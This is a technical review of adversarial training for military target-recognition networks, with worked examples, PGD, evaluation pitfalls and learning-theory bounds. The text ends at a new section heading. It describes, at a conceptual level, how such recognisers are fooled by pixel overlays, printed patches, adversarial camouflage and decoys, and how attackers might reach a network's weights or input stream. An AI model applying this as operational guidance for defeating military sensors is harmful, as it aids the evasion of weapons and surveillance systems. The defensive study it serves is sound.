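# Adversarial training of military target-recognition models: robustness and costs

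## Target-recognition models, how they are deceived, and what adversarial training does

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and identifies their type. Armed forces want it for searching large areas quickly, choosing which images a drone should send back over a low-bandwidth radio link, and steering a missile in its last seconds of flight. Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, reserves the term ATR for fully automatic systems, such as the missile, and uses "aided recognition" when the software marks up an image and a human operator decides. Both kinds increasingly rely on neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that engineers fit to labelled example images.

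Someone who knows how a neural network computes its answer can alter an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a confident wrong answer. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training is one of the main countermeasures. Engineers make adversarial examples against the network while it is still learning and train it on them with the correct labels. This raises scores in the laboratory, but it is harder to tell whether it helps a system that has to find a real tank, largely because that depends on what an enemy can actually change.

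### What the sensors deliver

A visible-light camera records reflected light. The network receives a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three if the image is in colour), usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Paint, netting and shadow change those numbers.

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which every object emits according to its temperature and surface. Military imagers mostly work in two bands, the mid-wave (wavelengths of about 3 to 5 micrometres) and the long-wave (about 8 to 12). The image is again grey, but the appearance of the same scene varies far more. An aircraft that has taxied away can leave a trace in the image, because the patch of runway it shaded is cooler than the rest. Ratches points out that a vehicle's signature changes between day and night, from season to season, after rain, and when the vehicle moves or fires.

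Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own radio pulses and combines the echoes gathered along a flight path into an image, so it works at night and through cloud. According to the Alaska Satellite Facility's *SAR* guide, the instrument measures the time and strength of the returning signal, and the strength sets each pixel's brightness. By NASA's rules of thumb for reading the images, calm water and other smooth surfaces look black because the pulse bounces away from the receiver, rough surfaces look bright, and tall objects appear to lean over whatever is next to them. A vehicle appears as a small cluster of bright points, called scatterers, and a printed pattern can change its colours without changing its echo.

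Networks also differ in what they do with the image. A classifier receives a small picture of one object and picks a label from a fixed list. *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper on running radar recognisers on low-power hardware, uses pictures of 128 by 128 pixels from MSTAR, a public radar dataset of ground vehicles with ten classes. A detector receives the whole scene and has to find the objects as well as label them. It outputs a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Dudgeon and Lacoss (1993), in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition*, observed that a system could in principle look for each target type everywhere in the scene, without a separate search, but that this took too much processing to be practical. ATR systems therefore generally began with a detection stage that discarded most of the data. Many modern detectors find and label objects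 in a single network.

Ratches describes four increasingly specific levels of target discrimination in army usage. Detection separates a target from clutter, classification a tracked vehicle from a wheeled one, recognition a tank from a truck, and identification an M1 tank from a T-72. The distinction matters for security because deceiving a classifier makes the system misname something it has already found, while deceiving a detector can make it miss the vehicle altogether, so that nobody examines it further.

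### Four ways to deceive a recogniser

In a **digital pixel attack**, the attacker edits the image between the sensor and the network. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, tested this on visible and mid-wave infrared footage of nine vehicles, seven of them Soviet military types, filmed at ranges of one kilometre or more. They computed a single faint overlay for the whole frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. They optimised it on two of the vehicles and tested it on the other seven. On daytime infrared footage, the overlay cut the detector's average precision, scored from 0 to 100, from 62 to 2. In a companion test across ranges, random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

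To compute the overlay, an attacker needs the network's architecture, weights and gradients, which van Lier and colleagues suggest could come from an insider, cyber theft or captured hardware. To use it, the attacker needs access only to the network's input, such as the camera's output stream, which could come through a software update, the supply chain or a maintenance visit. They think a successful attack is generally improbable, given how armed forces guard their systems, though the damage could be severe. The overlays were also less effective on footage they were not made for. The one made for daytime infrared reduced average precision by only 29% on visible-light footage, and the one made for visible light reduced it by only 2% on night-time infrared. Each kind of footage had its own detector, so these figures reflect a change of network as well as a change of sensor.

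**Adversarial patches.** A patch is a printed or attached pattern that covers a small part of an object or its surroundings. The attacker no longer has to touch the data stream, since the enemy's own camera brings the pattern in. The price is that the pattern has to work after printing, under conditions that nobody controls: *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) lists changes of viewpoint and light, sensor noise, motion and background clutter. The usual remedy is to average the attack over many random transformations of the image while optimising it, so that the finished pattern works under most of them. The attacker also needs a network to practise on, though it need not be the enemy's. In the threat model of *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), the attacker knows everything about one person detector while designing the patch and then expects it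 to work against detectors he has never seen. (For repeatability, that study displays its patches on a flat screen, which is kinder to them than a creased T-shirt would be.)

**Adversarial camouflage** covers most of an object's surface with an optimised pattern meant to work from many angles, whereas a patch stops working when the camera can no longer see it. *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on defending detectors, describes two versions for clothing: a repeating texture, so that any piece of the cloth contains the adversarial pattern, and a texture that imitates ordinary camouflage. Researchers have made similar patterns for vehicles. Camouflage takes more preparation than a patch, because the attacker has to optimise the pattern across many views of the object and then paint or wrap every vehicle. It requires no more access to the enemy's system than a patch does.

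**Decoys.** A decoy is an object built to be mistaken for a target, such as an inflatable tank. Its builder doesn't need a neural network, only a fair idea of what the enemy's sensors detect: a shape for the camera, a heat source for the thermal imager, and metal for the radar. Decoys add false targets, whereas the other methods usually hide real ones. A classifier that lists only target types has no correct label for a decoy unless its designers have added a reject class, an output meaning "none of these".

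Digital pixel changes are by far the easiest of the four to describe mathematically, and the theory of adversarial training developed around them. But *PBCAT* calls physically realisable attacks the more urgent problem for detectors.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form by putting an attacker inside that average:

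$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $D$ the source of the images, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the change that the attacker adds. The condition under the "max" is the perturbation budget, which allows no pixel to change by more than $\epsilon$. A common choice is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. The inner problem is to find the most damaging change allowed to each image. The outer problem is to find weights that keep the average loss low under those changes. If the resulting loss were close to zero, no attack within the budget would work, however it was produced. This guarantee would not cover changes that exceed the budget.

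Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the image in small steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ reduces any pixel change that exceeds the budget to the maximum allowed. One training step then runs as follows.

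1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within its budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed, compute the loss, and work backwards through the network to get its gradient with respect to every pixel.
4. Shift each pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and pull it back if it has left the budget.
5. Repeat the last two operations a set number of times. Mądry and colleagues used 7 repetitions on small colour photographs; Wickramasinghe and colleagues use 10 on radar images.
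6. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and change the weights in the direction that lowers it.
7. Throw the altered images away. The next time the same picture comes up, the weights will have changed and so will the best attack on them.

Every repetition costs another pass forwards and backwards through the network, which is why adversarial training is expensive.

Adversarial training updates the weights as if the altered image were fixed, although an attacker would respond to the new weights with a new alteration. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this. If the inner maximum is exact and the function is smooth enough, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, as Mądry and colleagues admit, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily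 in their experiments. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that PGD gets close to the worst case, at least among attacks that follow gradients.

The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack. An older attack needs less computation because it takes a single step of full size $\epsilon$. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against it with a large $\epsilon$, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples the attack produced and had no resistance to PGD.

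### A worked example with two inputs

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived the exact solution to the inner problem for a linear classifier. For example, a classifier might have two inputs, the brightness of a thermal image over the front ($x_1$) and the rear ($x_2$) of a vehicle. Its score is $s = 2x_1 - x_2$. A positive score means "tank" and a negative one means "truck".

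A tank produces the inputs $(0.6,\ 0.5)$. The score is $1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$, so the model correctly classifies it as a tank. Suppose the attacker can change each input by up to 0.3, a large limit chosen to keep the arithmetic readable. The attacker lowers the score most by moving each input against the sign of its weight, so the worst perturbation is $(-0.3,\ +0.3)$. The inputs become $(0.3,\ 0.8)$ and the score becomes $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, which makes the model classify the tank as a truck.

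The score fell by 0.9, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.3 \times (2+1)$. The same formula holds for any linear classifier, and it explains why tiny changes to real images can cause large errors. A 128 by 128 radar picture has 16,384 pixels, so with a budget of 8/255 per pixel, a linear score can shift by about 514 times the average absolute weight. Random noise has no such effect because its contributions mostly cancel. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% under the worst perturbation.

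The weight update uses the logistic loss, which for a tank is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. This loss is 0.40 on the original input and 0.80 on the altered one. The update lowers the loss by adding a multiple of the input to the weights, and the multiple is larger when the score is more wrong. With a learning rate of 1, the altered input gives an update of $0.55 \times (0.3,\ 0.8)$, or about $(0.16,\ 0.44)$, which changes the weights from $(2,\ -1)$ to $(2.16,\ -0.56)$.

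The sum of the absolute weights, which is the attacker's leverage, has dropped from 3 to about 2.73. An attack with the same budget now lowers the tank's score only to 0.20, so the model still labels it correctly. An ordinary training step on the unaltered input would have produced the weights $(2.20,\ -0.83)$, which raise the leverage slightly and still leave the worst-case score just below zero.

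Suppose a truck has the inputs $(0.2,\ 0.7)$. The original weights correctly gave it a score of $-0.3$, but after the adversarial update it scores $+0.04$, so the classifier mistakes an unaltered truck for a tank. In practice the training data would also include the truck, which would pull the weights the other way. But no amount of training can make the classifier label both vehicles correctly under every allowed perturbation, because the point $(0.4,\ 0.6)$ lies within the perturbation budget of both and can have only one label.

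### Scores and what they depend on

Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate are recurring measures in this field. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack then causes errors on 30 of those 90. Its clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, is 90%. Its robust accuracy, measured under a stated attack, is 60%. The attack success rate counts only the images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, so it is 30 out of 90, or 33%. This denominator can make a poor classifier look robust. If a classifier labels 45 of 100 images correctly and an attack causes errors on 5 of those, the attack success rate is only 11%, but the robust accuracy is 40%.

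Detectors need a different measure, since they can also raise false alarms. If a scene holds ten tanks and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them on tanks, its precision is 75% (six of eight boxes) and its recall is 60% (six of ten tanks). A lower confidence threshold finds more tanks but raises more false alarms. Average precision (AP) combines the results at all thresholds into one number from 0 to 100. A box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. AP can hide how many of the targets the detector finds, which is what an operator most wants to know. When van Lier and colleagues varied the strength of their overlay, AP was 16 at a budget of 6/255 and 18 at 5/255, but the detector found 37% of the vehicles at 6/255 and only 14% at 5/255.

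Every score under attack depends on the threat model, which is the statement of what an attacker knows, what he may change and what he wants. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence, since without one no experiment could prove the defence wrong. Of the three parts, the attacker's knowledge has the most levels. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, sort attacks into white-box attacks, where the attacker has the network itself; attacks where he can only send it inputs and observe the output; and transfer attacks, where he optimises on one network and uses the result against another.

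Results from one network show how much this matters. Mądry and colleagues trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The budget is 8 brightness steps out of 255 in every row.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| One step, made on the network itself | 56.1% |
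| PGD, 7 steps, made on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, made on the network itself | 45.8% |

Both 86% and 46% are real measurements of this network's robustness, and a larger budget would lower the figure further. An attacker who may change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier can label. So when Wickramasinghe and colleagues report 97.6% clean accuracy and 75.7% robustness for one of their radar classifiers, the second figure is accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. It does not measure the effect of physical changes to the vehicle, such as bolting on a metal plate.

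Carlini and colleagues argue that a network that is not robust to small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too, but that passing this test does not show a network can handle those threats. That seems right, so the pixel test is useful for rejecting a military recogniser, but passing it is a weak reason to trust one.

### Why the attacker must know about the defence

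An attack optimised against the defended model itself is called defence-aware or, in much of the literature, adaptive. Testing a defence only with images made to fool the undefended network can overstate its robustness, because those images exploit the old network's weaknesses. Suppose 100 attacked images all fooled an undefended network, and the defender then changes the network so that it classifies 90 of them correctly. If the attacker optimises the images afresh against the changed network, that same network may classify only 30 correctly.

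The two-input classifier shows how the wrong test can make a weak defence look strong. Suppose the defender hides the score and outputs only the word "tank" or "truck". This hard threshold is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. PGD never leaves the unaltered tank, and the defence appears perfect, but the classifier still labels the input $(0.3,\ 0.8)$ a truck. An attacker who knows about the threshold can replace it with a smooth function when computing the gradient, and finds that input at once. Researchers call this effect gradient masking, and it has made many ineffective defences appear to work.

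It has also proved hard to eliminate. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive tests, but these were often borrowed from attacks on earlier defences, with little thought for how the new one worked. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues also found that several papers had combined a new defence with adversarial training and achieved less robustness than adversarial training gives alone. If the attack used in training does not reliably find adversarial examples, the trained network will not resist a stronger attack.

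Even with a good set of attacks, averaging the results can make a defence look more robust than it is. If two attacks each fool 20 of 100 images, with no overlap, each alone leaves 80% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each image leaves 60%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. It also recommends starting the evaluation again whenever the defender modifies the system.

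The military keeps its networks secret, which gives some protection, since the transfer attacks in the table above were much weaker than the white-box ones. But Carlini and colleagues invoke a principle of cryptography, that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a small key, which must be easy to replace and impossible to extract. The weights of a network inside a drone that may crash in enemy territory meet neither requirement. The white-box score is therefore best read as a floor, and the transfer score as what the defender may get while the weights stay secret and the enemy's practice networks remain poor.

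A robustness gain measured in the laboratory will carry over to the field only if four conditions hold. First, the changes used in training must cover what the enemy will really do to a vehicle, or the robustness must extend to other kinds of change. Second, the gain must survive an enemy who has studied the defended system. Third, users must be willing to accept any loss of ordinary accuracy and the extra data and computing required, given that most of the images a recogniser processes are not under attack. Fourth, the test images must resemble the battlefield. Ratches noted in 2011 that university researchers had developed their algorithms on civilian vehicles on American highways because military imagery is typically classified. He judged extrapolation from there to realistic military scenes "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

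## What theory says about lost accuracy and the need for data

Hardening the two-input classifier against attack made it misclassify an unaltered truck as a tank. Image networks also tend to lose accuracy on unaltered images under adversarial training, and there are two main explanations. Accuracy and robustness may conflict in the data themselves, in which case more images will not help, or the networks may need more training images. Researchers have studied both possibilities in artificial problems simple enough to solve exactly.

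### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known argument that robustness and accuracy conflict. The paper uses a problem with two equally common classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, which could stand for tanks and trucks. Every example has one strong feature, perhaps a visible gun barrel, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, perhaps faint regularities in the brightness of single pixels, each with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

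A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all of them is very informative because averaging shrinks the noise to $1/\sqrt d$ and leaves the mean at $\eta y$. If $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$, the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. With 7,744 weak features, $\eta$ is about 0.034. An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta$, or about 0.07, can move the mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so the average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A change of this size is far too small to reverse the strong feature.

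This attack limits every classifier. Let $a$ be a classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is right, and $b$ its error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is wrong, both averaged over the two classes. Its clean error is

$$e = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

Now the attacker reverses the weak features of a tank. If the tank's strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like a clean truck whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier calls such trucks tanks with probability $b$, so the attacked tank gets its correct label with probability $b$. If the tank's strong feature is wrong, the result looks like a clean truck with nothing amiss, and gets the label "tank" with probability $a$. Robust accuracy is therefore at most

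$$p\,b + (1-p)\,a \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\Big[(1-p)\,b + p\,a\Big] = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e,$$

where the inequality needs only that $p$ is at least one half.

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 1% clean error has at most 19% robust accuracy. In 100 clean images, the strong feature points to the wrong class in five. A classifier that makes only one error must go against the strong feature in at least four of those five. The attacker makes the other 95 images look like the five, so the classifier goes against the strong feature in at least four fifths of them too and gets at most 19 right. With 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack.

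More data cannot raise this limit, which applies even to a classifier that knows the probabilities exactly. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a standard type of linear classifier, adversarial training finds the robust solution here by driving the weights on the weak features to zero, while ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. When they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, the adversarially trained one similarly ignored every pixel whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by the budget.

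*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. The objection has some merit, because once the attacker has reversed the weak features, the example is a typical member of the other class, and nobody could recover the original label from the numbers alone. But it matters less for a target recogniser, where the label depends on what the vehicle actually is, so a tank that looks exactly like a truck is still correctly labelled a tank.

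### Whether real classes are far enough apart

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into natural error, from inputs that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack, and boundary error, from inputs that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. For the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues attacked with 20-step PGD, the natural error was 12.7% and the boundary error 41.5%. Researchers dispute whether training can reduce boundary error without increasing natural error.

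Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust. They call classes $r$-separated if any two examples with different labels differ by at least $2r$ in some pixel. If classes are $r$-separated, a perfect classifier exists for any attack with a budget up to $r$. It assigns each image to the class of the closest example. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the others. After a change of at most $r$, it is still within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from any other. The tank and truck in the two-input example fail the condition because they are 0.4 apart, and a budget of 0.3 requires a separation of 0.6.

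Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images with different labels in four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the closest such pair of training images was 0.21 apart, while the usual perturbation budget is 0.031. In a dataset of house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images. They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to these tasks, and that the example of Tsipras and colleagues depends on overlapping classes.

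The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they look. Two pictures count as far apart if a single pixel differs enough, which is almost certain to happen by chance among thousands of pixels. Data from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on that problem. With 7,744 weak features, two examples from opposite classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, and separation requires only 0.14. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions and their measurements only samples. *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023) agrees that inconsistencies like those in the Tsipras example do not cause the observed trade-off, but does not accept that a network matching the true boundary must exist.

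It is clearer that today's networks fall well short of whatever limit there is. One network that Yang and colleagues adversarially trained resisted PGD on 93% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% of the test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap but left it large. Such a large gap suggests a shortage of data.

### How many images robustness takes

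Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how much more data robustness requires in another artificial problem. The learner has to infer a fixed pattern $\theta$ from labelled examples of two classes. An example of the first class is $\theta$ plus independent noise of size $\sigma$ on each of $d$ pixels, and an example of the second class is $-\theta$ plus the same kind of noise. The entries of $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, and $\sigma$ may grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$.

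A simple way to train a linear classifier is to reverse the sign of the examples from the second class, average them with the rest, and use the result as the weights. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy, because the match between the weights and a new image adds up over all the pixels, to about $d$, while most of the noise cancels.

Under attack, the noise in the weights no longer cancels, because the amount an attacker can shift the score grows with the absolute weights, and an error in a weight adds to it whatever its sign. After $n$ examples, the noise on each weight is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. As long as that noise dominates, an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can shift the score by roughly $\epsilon\, d\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. The attack fails once this is less than $d$, which happens when $n$ exceeds about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ can be of order $\sqrt d$, the number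 of examples needed can be of order $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$.

Schmidt and colleagues prove this rigorously, up to a logarithmic factor:

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt d} \;\le\; c'.$$

The lower bound holds for every learning method. With too few examples, the best available estimate of the pattern is so faint that the attacker can subtract it from the image without exceeding the budget, which leaves the learner no information about the image's class. One fixed change per class is enough against any method, similar to the single overlay that van Lier and colleagues computed for a whole frame. The bound also applies if no one attacks individual images but the whole class shifts by that amount, as it might after a change in weather.

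For a radar picture of 88 by 88 pixels, which has $d = 7{,}744$ inputs, the proofs place the number of images needed for robustness somewhere between less than one and 352. In the detailed version of the upper bound, $64\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough, which comes to 352 at the largest budget covered ($\epsilon=1/4$). The lower bound is $\epsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$, which is 0.08 of an image even with $\sigma^2$ set generously at 88. These constants don't support multiplying by $\sqrt d = 88$ to conclude that a recogniser that needs 100 images for ordinary accuracy needs 8,800 for robustness. The square root describes how the requirement grows with the size of the picture. If the model held, doubling the side of the picture would roughly double the number of examples needed for robustness, but real radar pictures are not two clouds of independent noise.

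The penalty also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues made every pixel either $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier that first rounds each pixel to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough for robustness. This rounding helped on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

### Guarantees that hold for any data

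Both artificial problems assume a particular source of data. Learning theory also has guarantees that hold for any source, with the number of examples needed depending on how flexible the classifiers are. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, it is about the number of values in each input, so about 7,744 for the radar picture. In ordinary learning, picking the member of the family with the fewest training errors is enough if the VC dimension is finite.

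Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that this recipe can fail under attack. They constructed a family of classifiers with a VC dimension of 1 in which each classifier has a few "holes", points near some images where it gives the wrong answer. A training set reveals only the holes near the images it contains, so whichever classifier the learner picks may have undiscovered holes near new images. Picking the classifier with the fewest errors under attack, as adversarial training tries to do, therefore fails too. But because no two classifiers share a hole, a majority vote of three is right everywhere. They also proved that any family of finite VC dimension can be robustly learned, for any set of allowed changes, by combining its classifiers into one that lies outside the family. Their method could need a number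 of examples exponential in the VC dimension.

Two papers removed that exponential data requirement in 2026. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) trains many robust classifiers on random resamples of the training set and takes a majority vote. If some member of the family is perfectly robust, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the VC dimension, as in ordinary learning. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) keeps each training image with probability one half and takes a vote over the classifiers trained on the resulting subsets. This method matches the ordinary rate even when no member of the family is perfectly robust. In the worst case over all data sources, robust learning therefore needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

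This is consistent with the result from Schmidt and colleagues. Their two clouds of data points are an easy problem for ordinary learning, which needs only one example, while the worst case for linear classifiers needs thousands. Robustness raises the number of examples needed for the easy problem, but not above the worst-case figure. Which result is more relevant to a target recogniser depends on how easy its ordinary task is, and nobody has settled that for military imagery.

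The constants are unhelpful here as well. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof centres on a limit on errors of 60 times the VC dimension. For a linear classifier on the radar picture, that is about 465,000 errors, so the limit is uninformative for any smaller training set. It would be higher still for a neural network, which is much more flexible. Montasser also proves that, for some families of classifiers, the number of classifiers in the vote has to be exponential in the VC dimension, however many examples there are. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote among adversarially trained networks, each trained on a random half of the data, would carry robustness over to new images better than one network does. This question is still open, but testing it on a small radar dataset would take little computation.

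Another way to reduce the need for data is to accept weaker robustness. A proposition in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a constructed family of classifiers for which the amount of data needed returns to the rate for ordinary, non-robust learning if a small share of the allowed changes to an input may fool the classifier. This standard is reasonable for rain or sensor noise, which occur at random, but an enemy who can search for the changes that still work will use them.

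### Using images without labels

If robustness mainly lacks data, the additional images may not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested a method called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets together.

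The two-cloud problem shows why a learner that needs many images to resist the attack can manage with only a few labels. One labelled example already gives a classifier that is 99% accurate, so its labels for unlabelled images are nearly all correct. Averaging the images with those labels recovers the pattern almost as well as averaging images that a person has labelled.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images from a large collection of small web pictures. The resulting network beat earlier robust networks in both robust and clean accuracy, including one that had reached 57.4% robust and 87.1% clean accuracy after pre-training on other data. Training on the added images has to be adversarial, since ordinary self-training on them gave 96.4% clean accuracy but essentially no robustness. In a second test, they removed the labels from part of the house-number dataset,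 and robust self-training performed almost as well as it had with all the labels.

Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, connect this to the loss of clean accuracy. They attribute the loss to learning from a finite sample, whereas Tsipras and colleagues attribute it to a conflict that persists even with unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training removes the trade-off completely in noiseless linear regression. This setting is narrow, but their CIFAR-10 experiments cover several kinds of attack and training. The benefit seems to depend on the extra unlabelled images, because the performance gap between training and test images remained large when Yang and colleagues ran a version of the method on labelled data alone.

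### Scarce vehicles and plentiful footage

Labelled images of enemy vehicles are scarce, partly because an army can photograph the vehicles systematically only if it has captured or bought some. Much of the existing imagery is secret, as Ratches noted, so developers cannot easily pool it. A new sensor or wavelength makes part of the old collection obsolete. Each vehicle also needs many pictures because its appearance varies so much. A single picture for each combination of ten vehicle types, 36 directions, three heights, four seasons, day or night, and a warm or cold engine would already require 17,280 pictures.

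Having a short list of classes, such as MSTAR's ten, helps less than it seems to. According to Yang and colleagues, the distance between the two closest classes is what matters, and two models of tank can be very close. A detector also has to tell its few targets from the many other things in the landscape.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when the training set was small, most clearly on handwritten digits, because the altered images acted as extra training data. A military recogniser trained on a few hundred pictures might therefore lose less clean accuracy than results on large benchmarks suggest. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that a learner with prior knowledge of the pattern can need less data than their lower bound. Developers often know a vehicle's shape well enough to simulate its image, although networks trained on simulated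 images lose accuracy on real ones.

Unlabelled footage is plentiful, because surveillance drones record far more than analysts can label. Robust self-training looks well suited to using it, but the method relies on the first classifier's labels being mostly right, which is less likely when targets are rare. Suppose tanks appear in one frame in 10,000, and the classifier finds all of them but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other frames. In a million frames it will label about 10,100 as tanks, of which only 100 contain one. Carmon and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting suitable pictures from the web collection. An army would have to do the same, for example by keeping only footage from places where other intelligence has already located vehicles. It would also have to account for decoys in wartime footage, which self-training would teach the network to accept as tanks.

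### Where patches and decoys break the assumptions

Tsipras, Schmidt, Yang and their colleagues all assume an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. A patch instead changes a few pixels by as much as the printer allows. It can turn a black pixel white, a change of 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so a separation of 0.21 between classes offers no protection against it. Yang and colleagues warn that small-change attacks cover only a small portion of what is possible.

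The patch can also cover the strong feature that makes the network robust in the first model. A small perturbation budget cannot reverse that feature, but someone with physical access to the vehicle can hide it, for example by hanging a net over the gun barrel. A feature that is robust to small pixel changes may be among the easiest to cover, and a network that has learned to ignore everything else would then have little information left to identify the vehicle.

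The 2026 theorems are more general because they apply to any set of changes, such as every pattern that could cover 5% of a vehicle. But they require that the learner knows the set in advance and can find the classifier with the fewest errors under the worst of those changes. For patches, the defender has to guess the size, position and printing method that the enemy will choose. The theorems also assume that test images, before the attacker alters them, come from the same source as the training images. An enemy can violate this assumption by bringing a new vehicle or fighting in a different season.

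These results do not cover decoys, because they all concern an object that keeps its label while its image changes. A decoy is a different object with a different label, and its builder tries to make its image as close as possible to that of a real target. The enemy can therefore deliberately reduce the separation between "tank" and "not a tank".

Robustness to small changes could even make decoys more effective. An inflatable tank reproduces the strong features, the outline and the barrel, but is more likely to get the weak ones wrong, the faint details of texture and heat. Adversarial training teaches a network to disregard these weak features. This deduction comes from a toy model and none of the papers above tests it, but it is a reason to measure the false-alarm rate on decoys before and after adversarial training.

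## Accuracy and unseen attacks on large image benchmarks

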